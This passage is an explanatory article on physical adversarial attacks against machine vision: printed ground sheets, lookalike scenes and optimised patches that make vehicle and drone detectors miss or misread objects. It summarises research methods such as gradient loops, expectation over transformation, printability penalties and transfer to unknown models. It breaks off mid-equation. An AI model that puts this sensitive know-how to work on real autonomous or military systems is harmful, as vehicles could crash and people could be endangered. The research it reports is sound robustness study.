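# Camouflage and Fabricated Scenery Against Autonomous Vision Systems

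## What fabricated scenery does to a machine that sees

Camouflage against machine vision uses prints, paint and dummy objects to make a computer draw a false conclusion from a correct camera image. In a simple case, soldiers cover a trench on the route of an enemy's unmanned ground vehicle with a printed ground sheet, in this case a carpet or tarpaulin printed to look like level ground. The vehicle's software classifies the sheet as part of the field, its planner draws a path across it, and the vehicle falls into the trench.

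The trench is a made-up example, but vehicles of this type exist. A ground robot of Ukraine's "Lava" Unmanned Systems Regiment drove itself along 93 percent of a nearly 20-kilometre supply route, according to UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission*; a person took over for one stretch of 1.4 kilometres. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand with lidar (laser ranging) and built a three-dimensional model of it. According to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, onboard cameras and sensors recognise terrain and obstacles along the way, and the robot can carry on when its communication link fails. The mission may not have been the world's first. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reported a rival claim from a manufacturer, though that manufacturer had called an earlier mission only "maybe" the first.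 Ukrainian forces ran 31,398 logistics and evacuation missions with ground robots in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*. Remote operators still steer many of these machines, and each one that switches to automatic driving relies on a camera and a model instead of the operator's judgement.

### From the lens to the wheels

Marsal, Picard and colleagues (2026) published a complete driving system of this kind in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack*, so we can follow the picture of the trench through it step by step. They work in a laboratory shared by the French defence ministry's AI agency and the engineering school ENSTA. Their system runs on lidar or a single camera. They prefer the camera because a lidar costs more, draws about 20 watts compared with 2 for a camera, and is easier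 for others to detect.

In the camera version, a neural network called Depth Anything V2 first estimates the depth of every pixel from a single image, a task known as monocular depth estimation. These depths are relative, so they order the scene from near to far but don't give distances in metres. A second program therefore calculates real distances for a few distinctive points by tracking them from frame to frame and combining their movement with readings from a motion sensor. The system then finds the single scale and shift that, applied to the whole depth map, best match those distances.

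This produces a 3D cloud of points. A filter turns the cloud upside down, drops a simulated stiff cloth onto it, and treats the resting cloth as the ground. Anything more than 30 centimetres above that ground becomes an obstacle in a grid map. A planner searches the free cells for a path and sends speed commands to the robot. The robot's position comes from satellite navigation, motion sensors and the same point tracking. The robot reached its goal in all nine real runs with each sensor, but nine is a small sample. In simulation, with goals 30 metres away, the camera version succeeded in 43 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent for lidar under the same settings.

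This system may well estimate the depth of the printed sheet correctly, because a taut sheet over a trench is a flat surface, and a lidar would measure the same surface. Nothing rises 30 centimetres above the cloth, so the grid stays clear. The map puts the surface in the right place, but the system wrongly treats it as ground that can carry a vehicle.

*Autoware in Construction* (2026), on adapting road-driving software to building sites, identifies this gap even where no enemy is involved. Some ground is unsafe to cross, so a vehicle that has found the ground must also estimate its traversability, meaning whether the vehicle can cross it and at what risk. That estimate has to account for slope, roughness, material and "negative obstacles" such as holes, trenches and drop-offs. A planner can respond to an open ditch in its map. In the field tests of *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*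 (2026), one method avoided a ditch, while another, which takes speed into account, accelerated and jumped it. When the testers set the second method to plan for a slow vehicle, it also went around. A covered ditch never enters the map, so the planner cannot account for it.

Even if the fabric alone produces a flat surface, the print matters because many off-road systems also judge what the surface is made of. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a network labels each pixel with a surface type, and each type has a score for whether the robot should ride there. A bare tarpaulin might get an odd label and a poor score, but one printed with grass can get the score of grass. The robot also averages its scores over successive frames, weighted by confidence. This removes passing noise, but it would not correct a print that produces the same wrong label in every frame. On the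 off-road truck of *AlphaTruck* (2026), lidar measures elevation and obstacles, while the camera covers terrain beyond the lidar's reach. A false picture could therefore influence the route before the lidar has measured the terrain there.

Many vehicles and drones also carry an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a label and a confidence score. The detector will probably draw no box around a sheet that resembles soil. It can also fail by boxing an object that is absent or giving a real one the wrong label.

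Marsal and colleagues found by accident that the position estimate depends on texture. Their simulator repeated one texture across the ground and rendered vegetation with ghosting, so the point tracker failed and they had to supply true distances from the simulator. They did not have this problem on real terrain. However, the tracked points help estimate both the robot's position and the scale of its depth map, so a tracking error can affect both.

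### One image, many scenes

A depth network relies on assumptions because a single photograph does not determine the scene in front of the lens. A point at sideways offset X and distance Z from a camera with focal length f appears in the image at x = fX/Z. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so a one-metre boulder ten metres away and a two-metre boulder twenty metres away can fill exactly the same pixels. Even a flat board, if it has the right colour along every line of sight from one viewpoint, gives the same image from there as the landscape it depicts.

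According to *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025), infinitely many scenes could lie behind a single image. Learned depth estimation still works because real scenes mostly come from a small, typical part of that set, and a model can learn its regularities. The cues listed in *Any to Full* (2026) include the way texture grows finer with distance, the usual sizes of objects, and which object covers which. The same paper calls the ambiguity of scale fundamentally unsolved where reliable measurements are missing. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) adds that changing the focal length alters the relation between image content and real distance, and that many early methods assumed a fixed focal length.

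These depth cues are usually reliable in ordinary scenery, but a painter can reproduce all of them on a flat board. A second viewpoint helps because near points in a real landscape shift more than far ones between the two views (parallax), while points in a painted landscape shift as the board does. Depth models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Marsal and colleagues found that blurred edges in the depth map turned into large phantom obstacles that could block the robot, and they had to mask the pixels near each edge.

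A camera pointed at a printed sheet records light that really came off the sheet. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the image on its way to the computer, and data authentication shows whether anyone changed it in transit. Neither protects against the printed sheet, because nobody has altered the data.

Tampering with pixels inside the computer is a different attack that requires access to the machine. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the RAND research institute, sets it aside because an intruder already inside a military network can do more destructive things there. For attacks on cameras, the report assumes an opponent who has to change physical objects, for instance with stickers or paint. Jamming, also a different attack, drowns out a radio signal, such as the operator's link or satellite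 navigation. Self-driving partly counters jamming, as the Ukrainian robot's reduced need for a satellite link shows, but it makes the machine rely more on its cameras.

### Three routes and four effects

The trench sheet is a lookalike scene, a picture of something that is not there, and may fool people as well as machines. In the best-known example, from March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, sent a Tesla Model Y towards a wall painted to look like the road ahead. 98.7 The River's *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes Into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road* (2025) reports that the car, which relies on cameras, hit the wall at 40 miles per hour, while a Lexus with lidar stopped in time. This was a single demonstration made for entertainment, and OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) acknowledges that the wall was contrived.

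An optimised pattern is computed to cause an error in a vision model, and it often means nothing to people. Zhang and colleagues cite a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern led a vision algorithm to classify it as a rifle. Researchers call the pattern an adversarial patch when it occupies one area that an attacker can print and place in the scene.

Paint can also fool a vision model without a computer-optimized pattern. A model learns from training images and becomes unreliable on images unlike them, which are called out of distribution. When the RAND team filmed a Jeep from a drone, one of their three detection models often labelled it a building, although no deceptive pattern was in view. None of the three models had a category for Jeeps, and two were not designed for desert conditions. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes trucks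 with painted stripes that seem intended to cause this kind of error.

A person standing nearby would notice some of these alterations more easily than others. They would see stripes on a truck at once and still recognise the truck. The same holds for most printed patches, which tend to be large and colourful, although *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) was an early attempt to make them less conspicuous. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes alterations too faint for the human eye, but most of the methods it lists work on digital images. To work outdoors, a faint alteration has to survive printing, distance and changing light. A painted lookalike scene may fool a person too, at least from the viewpoint it was painted for.

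Fabricated scenery can make a human backup less useful. *AnyTraverse* (Sahu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes an off-road system that calls its operator only when it meets unfamiliar scenery or an unknown class of object. Odd paint on the ground might well trigger a call, but the system has no reason to call when it meets a convincing picture of ordinary grass.

Camouflage and fabricated scenery can cause four kinds of error. The system can miss an object that is present, or it can report something that is absent. C4ISRNET's *Security researchers fool car autopilot with stickers* (2019) covers tests of the second kind, in which three small white stickers on the road made a Tesla follow a lane that no human driver would have seen, into the oncoming side. The system can also misjudge ground, as in the trench case, where the surface is in plain view but the system wrongly judges whether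 the vehicle can cross it. Finally, it can place the vehicle wrongly on the map. Yan and Yin list the software that locates a vehicle while mapping its surroundings among the targets that researchers have attacked.

One print can have several of these effects. Rober's wall both hid an obstacle and showed a road that wasn't there. A missed object may never be noticed, while Zhang and colleagues point out that many false detections tie up the people who must check each alarm, until they perhaps start ignoring the system. Their experiments covered only hiding.

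### Dazzle ships, dummy airfields and an observer that can be copied

Armed forces painted and built false scenery long before computer vision existed. In 1917, while losing many ships to German submarines, Britain began covering merchant ships in clashing stripes and blocks of colour, which was called dazzle painting. Because paint could not hide a ship in all weathers, Norman Wilkinson, the marine artist in charge, wanted to deceive the attacker about the ship's size and course so that the torpedo would miss.

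Whether dazzle worked is still disputed. After the war, the British found no clear evidence that it had ever confused the enemy, while the Americans celebrated losing only 1 percent of their painted ships but did not compare them with unpainted ones. Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, recount this history and reanalyse the first measured experiment, in which Leo Blodgett, an MIT student, had observers judge the course of model ships through a periscope. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60 degrees, but the reanalysis found that the paint shifted the apparent course by only about 7 degrees. A larger bias, of roughly 19 to 23 degrees, shifted the apparent course towards the horizon whether or not a ship was painted with dazzle. A modern experiment, *Dazzle camouflage*, found that this bias typically cancelled the benefit of the shift caused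 by the paint, though the patterns did reduce the bias somewhat.

Decoys instead gave the enemy something to find. In the Second World War, armies set out dummy tanks, and Britain built dummy airfields and towns to draw German bombers away from real ones. A US patent, *Deception pattern for camouflage*, is a forerunner of the printed ground sheet. It covers a ground pattern that obscures an object standing on it. Later, BLDGBLOG's essay *Robot War and the Future of Perceptual Deception* described a future in which whole cities are refitted with light-absorbing fabrics and reflective ornament to confuse invading robots.

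Wilkinson could try his designs on colleagues at a periscope, but he had no U-boat commander to test them on. A vision model is a file, so an attacker who obtains a copy can try thousands of designs on it before printing one, and every vehicle that runs the same file is liable to the same mistake. An attack made with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. The attacker either queries the model, where that is possible, and works from its answers, or trains a substitute model and hopes that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the real target.

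Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowing the model helps an attacker. They trained a simple network to sort small pictures into ten categories, and it was right 73 percent of the time. A white-box attack cut its accuracy to 8 percent, worse than random guessing. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the right design for the substitute model still cut accuracy to 18 percent, or to 20 percent when the substitute was trained on heavily blurred pictures. Keeping the model secret therefore preserved about ten percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn that the network was deliberately simple and that results will vary from case to case. The attacks also altered the digital images directly rather than physical scenes.

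The same team did much worse outdoors, even with full knowledge of the models. Patches that cut detection almost to zero on the computer disrupted it only at some heights when printed and fixed to the Jeep. Above roughly 100 feet they stopped working, because the drone's camera could no longer resolve the pattern. This limit matters most for patches meant to fool aircraft, since a ground vehicle drives towards the sheet in its path and the print fills more of the image as it approaches.

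## How a deceptive pattern is computed and printed

An attacker computes a deceptive pattern with the same mathematics, and much of the same software, that engineers use to train a vision model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers for a fixed set of images are right. The attacker instead leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the colours in one part of an image until the model's answer is wrong. This computation needs little hardware. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used a workstation with one consumer graphics card.

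### The optimisation loop

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide cars from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector that they had retrained on overhead images of cars. YOLOv3 gives each candidate box an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains any object at all. Because they wanted the detector to find no car, their loss, the number that the optimisation reduces, was the highest objectness score in the image. The loss is different when the attacker wants a different wrong answer. To make a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, for instance, an attacker uses a loss that measures how far the model's answer is from "speed limit".

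The pattern starts as random colours. A program pastes it into photographs of the place at the size it would have there, and varies its rotation, brightness and contrast. The detector processes the altered images, and the program records the loss.

The next step is to find out which colour changes would lower that loss. A pattern of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and nudging them one at a time would take as many runs of the model. Backpropagation, the method that engineers use for training, instead gives the effect of every value in one backward pass through the network. The resulting list of effects is the gradient, ∇L. The program then moves every colour a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

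P_new = P − η · ∇L(P)

The cycle repeats until the loss stops falling. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) used 3,000 steps to compute a decal for vehicle roofs. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 steps of eight images each to compute a pattern for the body of a car. Backpropagation only works if every calculation between the pattern and the score is differentiable, including the rendering. Researchers whose simulators were not differentiable either trained a second network to imitate the renderer or searched by trial and error with a genetic algorithm.

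The pattern doesn't have to bring the score down to zero, because a detector discards every box that scores below a set threshold. In the successful attacks on a detector that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, the decal lowered the vehicles' scores from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5.

### Averaging over many views

A pattern computed for a single photograph is of little use outdoors, since the next frame shows it from another distance and perhaps in another light. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2017 and applied to 3D-printed objects, including the turtle mistaken for a rifle. The attacker looks for the pattern with the lowest average loss over many conditions:

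P* = arg min over P of E[ L( M( R(x, P, t) ), y ) ]

Here x is a background image and t is a random draw of viewpoint, distance and lighting. R renders the pattern P into the image under those conditions, M is the model, and y is the wrong answer the attacker wants. L measures how far the model's output is from y, and E is the average over all x and t. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program draws one or a few random cases at each step and runs thousands of steps to average them out.

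A pattern designed to work across many vehicles and views is less effective on any one image than a pattern computed for that image. Shrestha and colleagues measured this on 24 simulated overhead images with a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. When they computed a separate printable decal for each image, the decals hid all 24 vehicles from the model. On average, the model also mislabelled 26 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single printable decal for all vehicles and views hid 42 percent of the vehicles, and the model mislabelled only 3 percent of the pixels outside the decal. Published pictures in which a small patch makes a model mislabel a large part of a scene may therefore show a pattern fitted to that one image.

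A pattern with a low average loss can still fail badly from certain angles. Lou and colleagues found that three earlier methods failed at similar angles although their patterns differed, probably because of the car's shape and the parts the pattern left bare. So they kept a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and light, and sampled the difficult combinations more often. They measured the result by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. Across six detectors, the pattern cut average precision to 0.068 with this sampling and to 0.097 without it.

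The evidence is mixed on whether an attacker gains by simulating rain, snow and fog when computing the pattern. Woo and Lee conclude that it doesn't help, because a roof pattern computed without weather lowered the detector's objectness scores by 73 percent and one computed with weather lowered them by only 54 percent. But in the same table, the pattern computed with weather reduced mean average precision to 4.1 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for the one without, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two measures disagree in this way for all three layouts they tried, in clear and in bad weather. The conclusion therefore depends on the measure, and a defender would probably care more about missed cars than about average scores.

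### Printable colours and smooth areas

A screen can show colours that a printer cannot make, so attackers add a penalty for such colours to the loss. Du and colleagues used the common version, the non-printability score:

NPS(P) = Σ over pixels of min over c in C of |p − c|

For each pixel in the pattern, the program measures the distance from its colour to the closest one in a list of printable colours. The sum of these distances is the penalty. For example, if a pixel is pure screen blue, with red, green and blue values of (0, 0, 1), and the closest printable colour is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), that pixel adds about 0.37 to the penalty.

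A second penalty, total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(P) = Σ √[ (p(u,v) − p(u+1,v))² + (p(u,v) − p(u,v+1))² ]

u and v are the pixel's coordinates in the pattern, and the sum runs over every pixel and colour channel. The penalty favours larger areas of similar colour, which survive printing and distance better than single-pixel speckle. The complete loss is the attack term plus these two penalties, each multiplied by a weight the attacker chooses.

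The weight on smoothness makes a large difference. In computer tests, Woo and Lee tried seven weights for a pattern laid around a car. Without a smoothness penalty, the pattern lowered the detector's scores by 33 percent. The reduction rose to 81 percent at a weight of 1 but fell to 47 percent at a weight of 40, because the pattern had become almost a single colour. They tested only one detector, so the best weight may well differ for others.

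Most researchers take the list of printable colours from a generic chart. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed 216 colours on their own printer, scanned the sheet and measured the results. The typical printed colour differed from the requested one by 14.4 units, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also on average 46 percent less saturated than requested.

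They then computed two decals with the same settings but different colours, one using an idealised set and the other using the measured inks, and repeated each computation three times. The measured inks, though duller, strengthened the attack on three of six ordinary segmentation models, by up to 12 percentage points. They weakened it by about as much on a model that takes its categories from written prompts, and by one or two points on two of four object detectors. An attacker who measures the printer first therefore seems to lose little, though these comparisons were simulated.

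Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the muted, smaller palette steered the optimisation towards coarser patterns that still work at a distance. Results from eleven more decals were evidence against this. Neither the number of inks nor higher saturation explained the difference. Three random palettes had the same number of inks and lightness as the measured one, and similar saturation, but different hues. Their success rates ranged from 3.5 to 13.6 percent. It is not known why some sets of hues suit an attack better than others.

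### The stop-sign experiment and what followed

In the best-known printed attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a model would read it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They shaped the stickers to resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs. Their method averages over conditions as described above, but they drew many of those conditions from real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, because they thought purely synthetic changes would miss some physical effects. The model misread the sign in 100 percent of the laboratory images and 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving car. On a second model, stickers worked in 80 percent of the stationary tests and 87.5 percent of the frames.

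These were white-box attacks on two classifiers that the team had built. A classifier only has to name a sign in a picture of it, whereas a driving system must first find the sign in the whole scene. Another group reported in the same year that altered road signs did not fool the object detectors of the time, though Eykholt's group later extended its method to one of those detectors. The experiment showed that a printed alteration can still fool a classifier when filmed by a moving camera, but it did not test a complete car that had to decide whether to stop.

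Later researchers replaced much of the photography with simulation. Du and colleagues object that the 2017 method requires an attacker to print a clean copy of the target and photograph it many times before computing anything. Lou and colleagues still start from photographs, but use them to build a three-dimensional model of the car that can be viewed from any direction. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft, coloured blobs. Ordinarily, each blob's colour may change with the viewing direction, so the optimisation can produce a pattern whose colours differ from left to right of the car, which no printer can reproduce. Lou and colleagues avoided this by storing the surface's own colour, roughness and metallic shine separately from the light that falls on it. They could then relight the car, and a second model adjusted the background to match. Removing this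 separation weakened the attack, raising the attacked detectors' average precision from 0.068 to 0.126.

Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as success. Any object on a car's roof can confuse a detector a little, so Shrestha and colleagues tested every decal against an ordinary one of the same size. Between half and nine tenths of the raw success against detectors came from simply having a decal there. After subtracting that effect, no detector lost more than 2.6 percentage points. Woo and Lee found a similar effect when they tested random colours on the roof. The random colours cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 20 percent, while the optimised pattern cut it to 6 percent. This doubt applies less to the 2017 result, because random stickers would be unlikely to make a system mistake a stop sign for one particular speed limit sign so consistently.

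### From the screen to the ground

Distance sets a hard limit on how much printed detail a camera can record. By the projection formula given earlier, an object of width W at distance d spans fW/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, one pixel covers 5 cm at 100 m, so a sheet 3 m wide spans 60 pixels. At 500 m, one pixel covers 25 cm and the sheet spans 12 pixels.

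Each pixel records roughly the average colour of the area it covers. A checkerboard of black and white 5 cm squares is barely visible at 100 m if the squares line up with the pixels, but at 500 m each pixel averages 25 squares and the board looks grey. The camera can distinguish at most 3,600 separate colour cells on the sheet at 100 m, but only 144 at 500 m. Shrinking the image before the model processes it reduces the number further.

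Shrestha and colleagues varied the altitude of a simulated camera above vehicles with a 2 m decal. The table gives their results for near-vertical views on one of the two models used to compute the decal. The pixel widths follow from the camera's focal length of 711 pixels.

| Altitude | Approximate width of the decal in the image | Vehicles hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 pixels | 69.1% |
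| 30–40 m | 36–47 pixels | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 pixels | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 23–28 pixels | 3.6% |

Each row is based on 55 to 68 views of only three vehicles, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is steep. A larger print helps because a decal twice as wide spans the same number of pixels from twice as far away, if the attacker enlarges the design with it.

A flat print looks compressed in one direction when viewed at an angle. In the same simulation, with all altitudes combined, the success rate fell from 28.9 percent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. A camera on a ground vehicle views the print at a much shallower angle than a drone does. If the camera from the example above is level and 1 m off the ground, and the 3 m sheet begins 10 m ahead, the sheet's near edge is 600 pixels wide, but its full length covers only about 46 rows of the image.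 A pattern for such a camera therefore needs different simulated views from a pattern for a drone.

Lighting changes how the colours appear. A glossy sheet reflects the sun or bright sky, which hides the printed colour, and a shadow across part of the sheet adds an edge that is not in the design. Lou and colleagues printed their pattern as stickers for a 1:24 model car and took about 1,200 photographs in three kinds of light. They had computed the pattern to fool YOLOv3, whose average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.18 in normal light, 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light. An earlier method, GCAC, lowered it to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in low light. When Du and colleagues printed roof patterns on coated paper for real cars, shade made no difference on a grey car and slightly strengthened the attack on a white one.

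Folds hide parts of the pattern and tilt others towards or away from the light. Researchers who printed a pattern on a T-shirt had to include the cloth's deformation in the optimisation, and a loose tarpaulin on rough ground presents a similar problem. Mud covers some areas, and dust lowers the contrast everywhere. Eykholt and colleagues list debris on the sign or the camera among the conditions an attack has to survive. Motion also blurs the image. A drone flying at 20 metres per second with an exposure of a hundredth of a second moves 20 cm while the shutter is open, which at 5 cm per pixel smears each point over four pixels. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a stationary camera, so their figures do not account for motion blur.

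### Results with real prints

Results with real prints vary widely, as these losses would suggest. Du and colleagues filmed three cars from a balcony at 40 m and from a drone at 60 m. In the street below the balcony, the roof pattern lowered objectness scores by 71 percent on the computer, and the printed version did about as well, at 66 to 80 percent. In the car park below the drone, the pattern lowered scores by 88 percent on the computer but by 25, 49 and 79 percent in print on the three cars. The computer and print figures are not quite the same measure, but that does not explain so wide a spread between the cars. Strips laid on the ground around a car did better than roof patterns on the computer but worse in print.

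Woo and Lee present their paper as a study of the step from computer to print, but its physical results match those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite in the caption. Woo and Lee's new evidence is all digital. Shrestha and colleagues cite the paper as independent support for a gap between simulation and reality, but that support is weaker than it looks because the outdoor measurements are several years old and were already known.

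Shrestha and colleagues photographed their own decals on two die-cast model vehicles. A scale model photographed from a proportionally shorter distance fills the same pixels as the real vehicle, but paint, surface finish and haze do not scale. The decal never hid the vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated altitudes. With so few pairs, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The detector in this test had missed about 5 percent of vehicles in simulation. At that rate, the decal would fail 21 times in a row about one time in three, so the test can't establish whether printing weakened the attack.

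This helps explain why Lou and colleagues succeeded on their model car. They photographed it from 20 to 50 cm, equivalent to roughly 5 to 12 m from a full-size car, and spread the pattern over the bodywork. Shrestha's decal had to work from much further away on a single flat panel and resemble an ordinary cargo design. Lou and colleagues report a lead of 0.061 in average precision over the best competing method, but their own table includes a stronger competitor, ACTIVE, over which the lead is 0.044.

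### Why a pattern can work on an unknown model

All of this assumes that the attacker can run the target model. The gradient step shows why a pattern computed on a substitute can also transfer. Call the substitute A and the target B. A small step that follows A's gradient changes B's loss by approximately

−η · (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The product in brackets is positive whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. In that case, each step that improves the pattern against A also improves it somewhat against B, even though the attacker never runs B.

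Two models have similar gradients to the extent that they rely on similar features of the image. They often do, partly because developers rarely train a vision model from scratch. They usually adapt a public model trained on a standard collection of images. Woo and Lee's detector, for example, was first trained on COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs, as were all six detectors in Lou's main comparison. An attacker can download the same public models. Attackers can also compute one pattern against several substitutes at once, which treats the choice of model as one more condition to average over. The pattern then has to exploit features that the substitutes share, and the unknown target may well share them too.

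A pattern computed on one detector may transfer to others very well or hardly at all. Lou and colleagues computed their pattern on YOLOv3 alone. In simulation, it cut the average precision of Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, from 0.57 to 0.02. It had far less effect on two larger models, cutting DINO from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP from 0.94 to 0.67. The Faster R-CNN result may be inflated because that detector and YOLOv3 were both trained on COCO.

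Shrestha and colleagues found transfer hard to predict even among models they had adapted to the same simulated city. On SegFormer-B0, one of the two models used to compute their decal, it hid about 13 percentage points more vehicles than the ordinary decal did. On DeepLabv3, which was not used to compute it, it hid 60 points more, though they flag the share of vehicles that this model found in clean images as anomalous. On SegFormer-B2, a larger version of SegFormer-B0, the gain was under 2 points. Results for two other models, ConvNeXt and Swin, were more typical. On ConvNeXt, the pattern computed on that model gained 15 points and the one computed on Swin gained 6. On Swin, the pattern computed on that model gained 6 points and the one computed on ConvNeXt gained 3.

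The comparison also shows defenders that a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. The first attack on Swin failed completely, but the cause was a problem with the optimisation rather than any immunity in Swin's design. The attack worked after the team changed the loss and the way the program handled the inks.

An attacker without access to the target model can therefore succeed, but can't reliably predict whether an attack will work. Some attackers can learn more about the target. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle to closely approximate its model, and Du and colleagues point out that the target may be a known open-source detector.

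### A picture that needs no model

To make a lookalike scene, an attacker needs only a photograph or a painter and can skip the steps above, including choosing a model and following its gradient. A picture of a road contains the edges, textures and perspective of real roads, and every model that recognises roads has had to learn some of these, so the picture transfers between models without extra work. The attacker can also check the picture by eye, whereas an optimised pattern has to be tested on a model.

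Printing and distance also do less harm to a lookalike scene. Printed grass that comes out slightly too dull still looks like grass, and real grass also loses its fine detail when seen from 500 m. A picture that shows depth still looks right from only one viewpoint, but a flat texture such as soil or gravel mostly avoids this problem. Glare, folds and a hard edge at the sheet's border can give away either kind of print.

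A lookalike scene offers a narrower choice of errors than an optimised pattern because it can only suggest what it depicts. An optimised pattern can in principle push a model towards any answer, including one that no person would think of. Attackers can try to combine the two by requiring an optimised pattern to stay close to an ordinary design, but this may make the attack much less effective. Shrestha and colleagues computed a 1.2 m decal first without constraints, then with limits on detail, smoothness and colour and a requirement that it resemble a cargo design. With these constraints, its success rate against the segmentation model used to compute it fell from 4.2 to 0.1 percent.

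## Printed ground that hides or invents objects seen from above

The roof patterns and decals described so far change the object the attacker wants to hide. An attacker can also leave the car or aircraft untouched and put a printed pattern on the ground around it. This can work because a detector's confidence in an object depends partly on pixels outside that object.

### How the surroundings enter the score

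An object detector's score for a car 20 pixels long can depend on an area of the image far wider than the box it draws around the car. A convolutional network, the most common design, computes each value in a layer from a small neighbourhood in the layer before, typically 3 by 3 values. After one such layer, a value depends on an area 3 pixels wide, after two layers on 5 pixels, and after ten on 21. The network also shrinks the image several times, which makes the area grow much faster.

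The network can learn to use this wider view during training because, from above, a car is a small patch of colour with few details, and its surroundings help to separate it from a skip or a shed. Woo and Lee list road texture, car park layout, shadows and contrast with the background among the cues a detector may use. They retrained their detectors on a public collection of images called Cars Overhead With Context, as did Du and colleagues.

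A detector's score for an object depends on the pixels of the background as well as those of the object, so an attacker can leave the object unchanged and optimise only the background. In a control test, Du and colleagues digitally pasted strips of random colours around cars, without covering the cars, and the objectness scores fell by 22 percent on average. Woo and Lee measured a 21 percent drop in the same kind of test, and their detector's mean average precision fell from 56 to 27 percent.

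Most research on printed attacks has focused on altering the object rather than its background. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, say this is because nobody can alter a background such as the sky. But when a camera looks down, the background is the ground, and anyone with access to the site can cover it.

### Strips around parked cars

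Du and colleagues designed their ground pattern for convenience, so that the owner can drive into a pattern that is already in place without altering the car. Three paper strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, enclosed the car on three sides. The roof pattern was a single sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m.

The fairest comparison comes from two cars parked in sunlight in the street below the balcony, because the team filmed each car with both kinds of pattern. On the grey car, the roof sheet lowered the average objectness score by 75 percent and the ground strips lowered it by 57 percent. On the white car, the reductions were 72 and 25 percent. In the computer tests, the strips had worked better, lowering the score by 81 percent compared with 71 percent for the roof sheet.

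These reductions hide a car only if they take its score below the detector's threshold of 0.5. In one published photograph, the strips cut a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288, so the detector would have missed it. A 25 percent reduction from the same starting score would leave about 0.69, and the detector would still report the car. The white car's 25 percent reduction is also close to what random strips achieved on the computer. The team filmed only optimised patterns outdoors, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the optimisation and how much from having bright paper on the road.

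The advantage of ground strips in digital tests also depends on the measure used. Woo and Lee repeated the comparison and call the strips the most effective layout because they lowered objectness scores by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for the roof pattern. But the roof pattern was marginally better at reducing mean average precision, which accounts for missed cars, lowering it to 6.0 percent compared with 7.5 percent for the strips.

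Woo and Lee suggest that ground strips lose more of their effect outdoors than roof sheets do because the strips must be in an exact position relative to the car, and that position changes with the viewpoint and with small errors in laying them out. A roof sheet moves with the car and stays in view. Geometry supports this explanation. A box-shaped vehicle of height h hides a stretch of ground behind it h · tan θ long, where θ is the camera's angle from vertical. For a vehicle 1.5 m high, that is 26 cm at 10 degrees, which is more than the width of a strip, and 1.5 m at 45 degrees. The vehicle can therefore hide a strip on its far side from a camera that still sees the whole roof.

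### The Contextual Background Attack

The Contextual Background Attack in *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers much more of the ground. It surrounds an aircraft with a printed background and changes nothing on the aircraft.

The program starts from a photograph of a model aircraft and computes a mask M, which is 1 on the aircraft and 0 everywhere else. It then builds the sheet P from two parts:

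P = A ⊙ M + B ⊙ (1 − M)

A is the photograph of the aircraft, B is the background pattern, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The optimisation may change only B. It minimises the following loss:

L = (1/n) · Σ s_i + α · TV(P)

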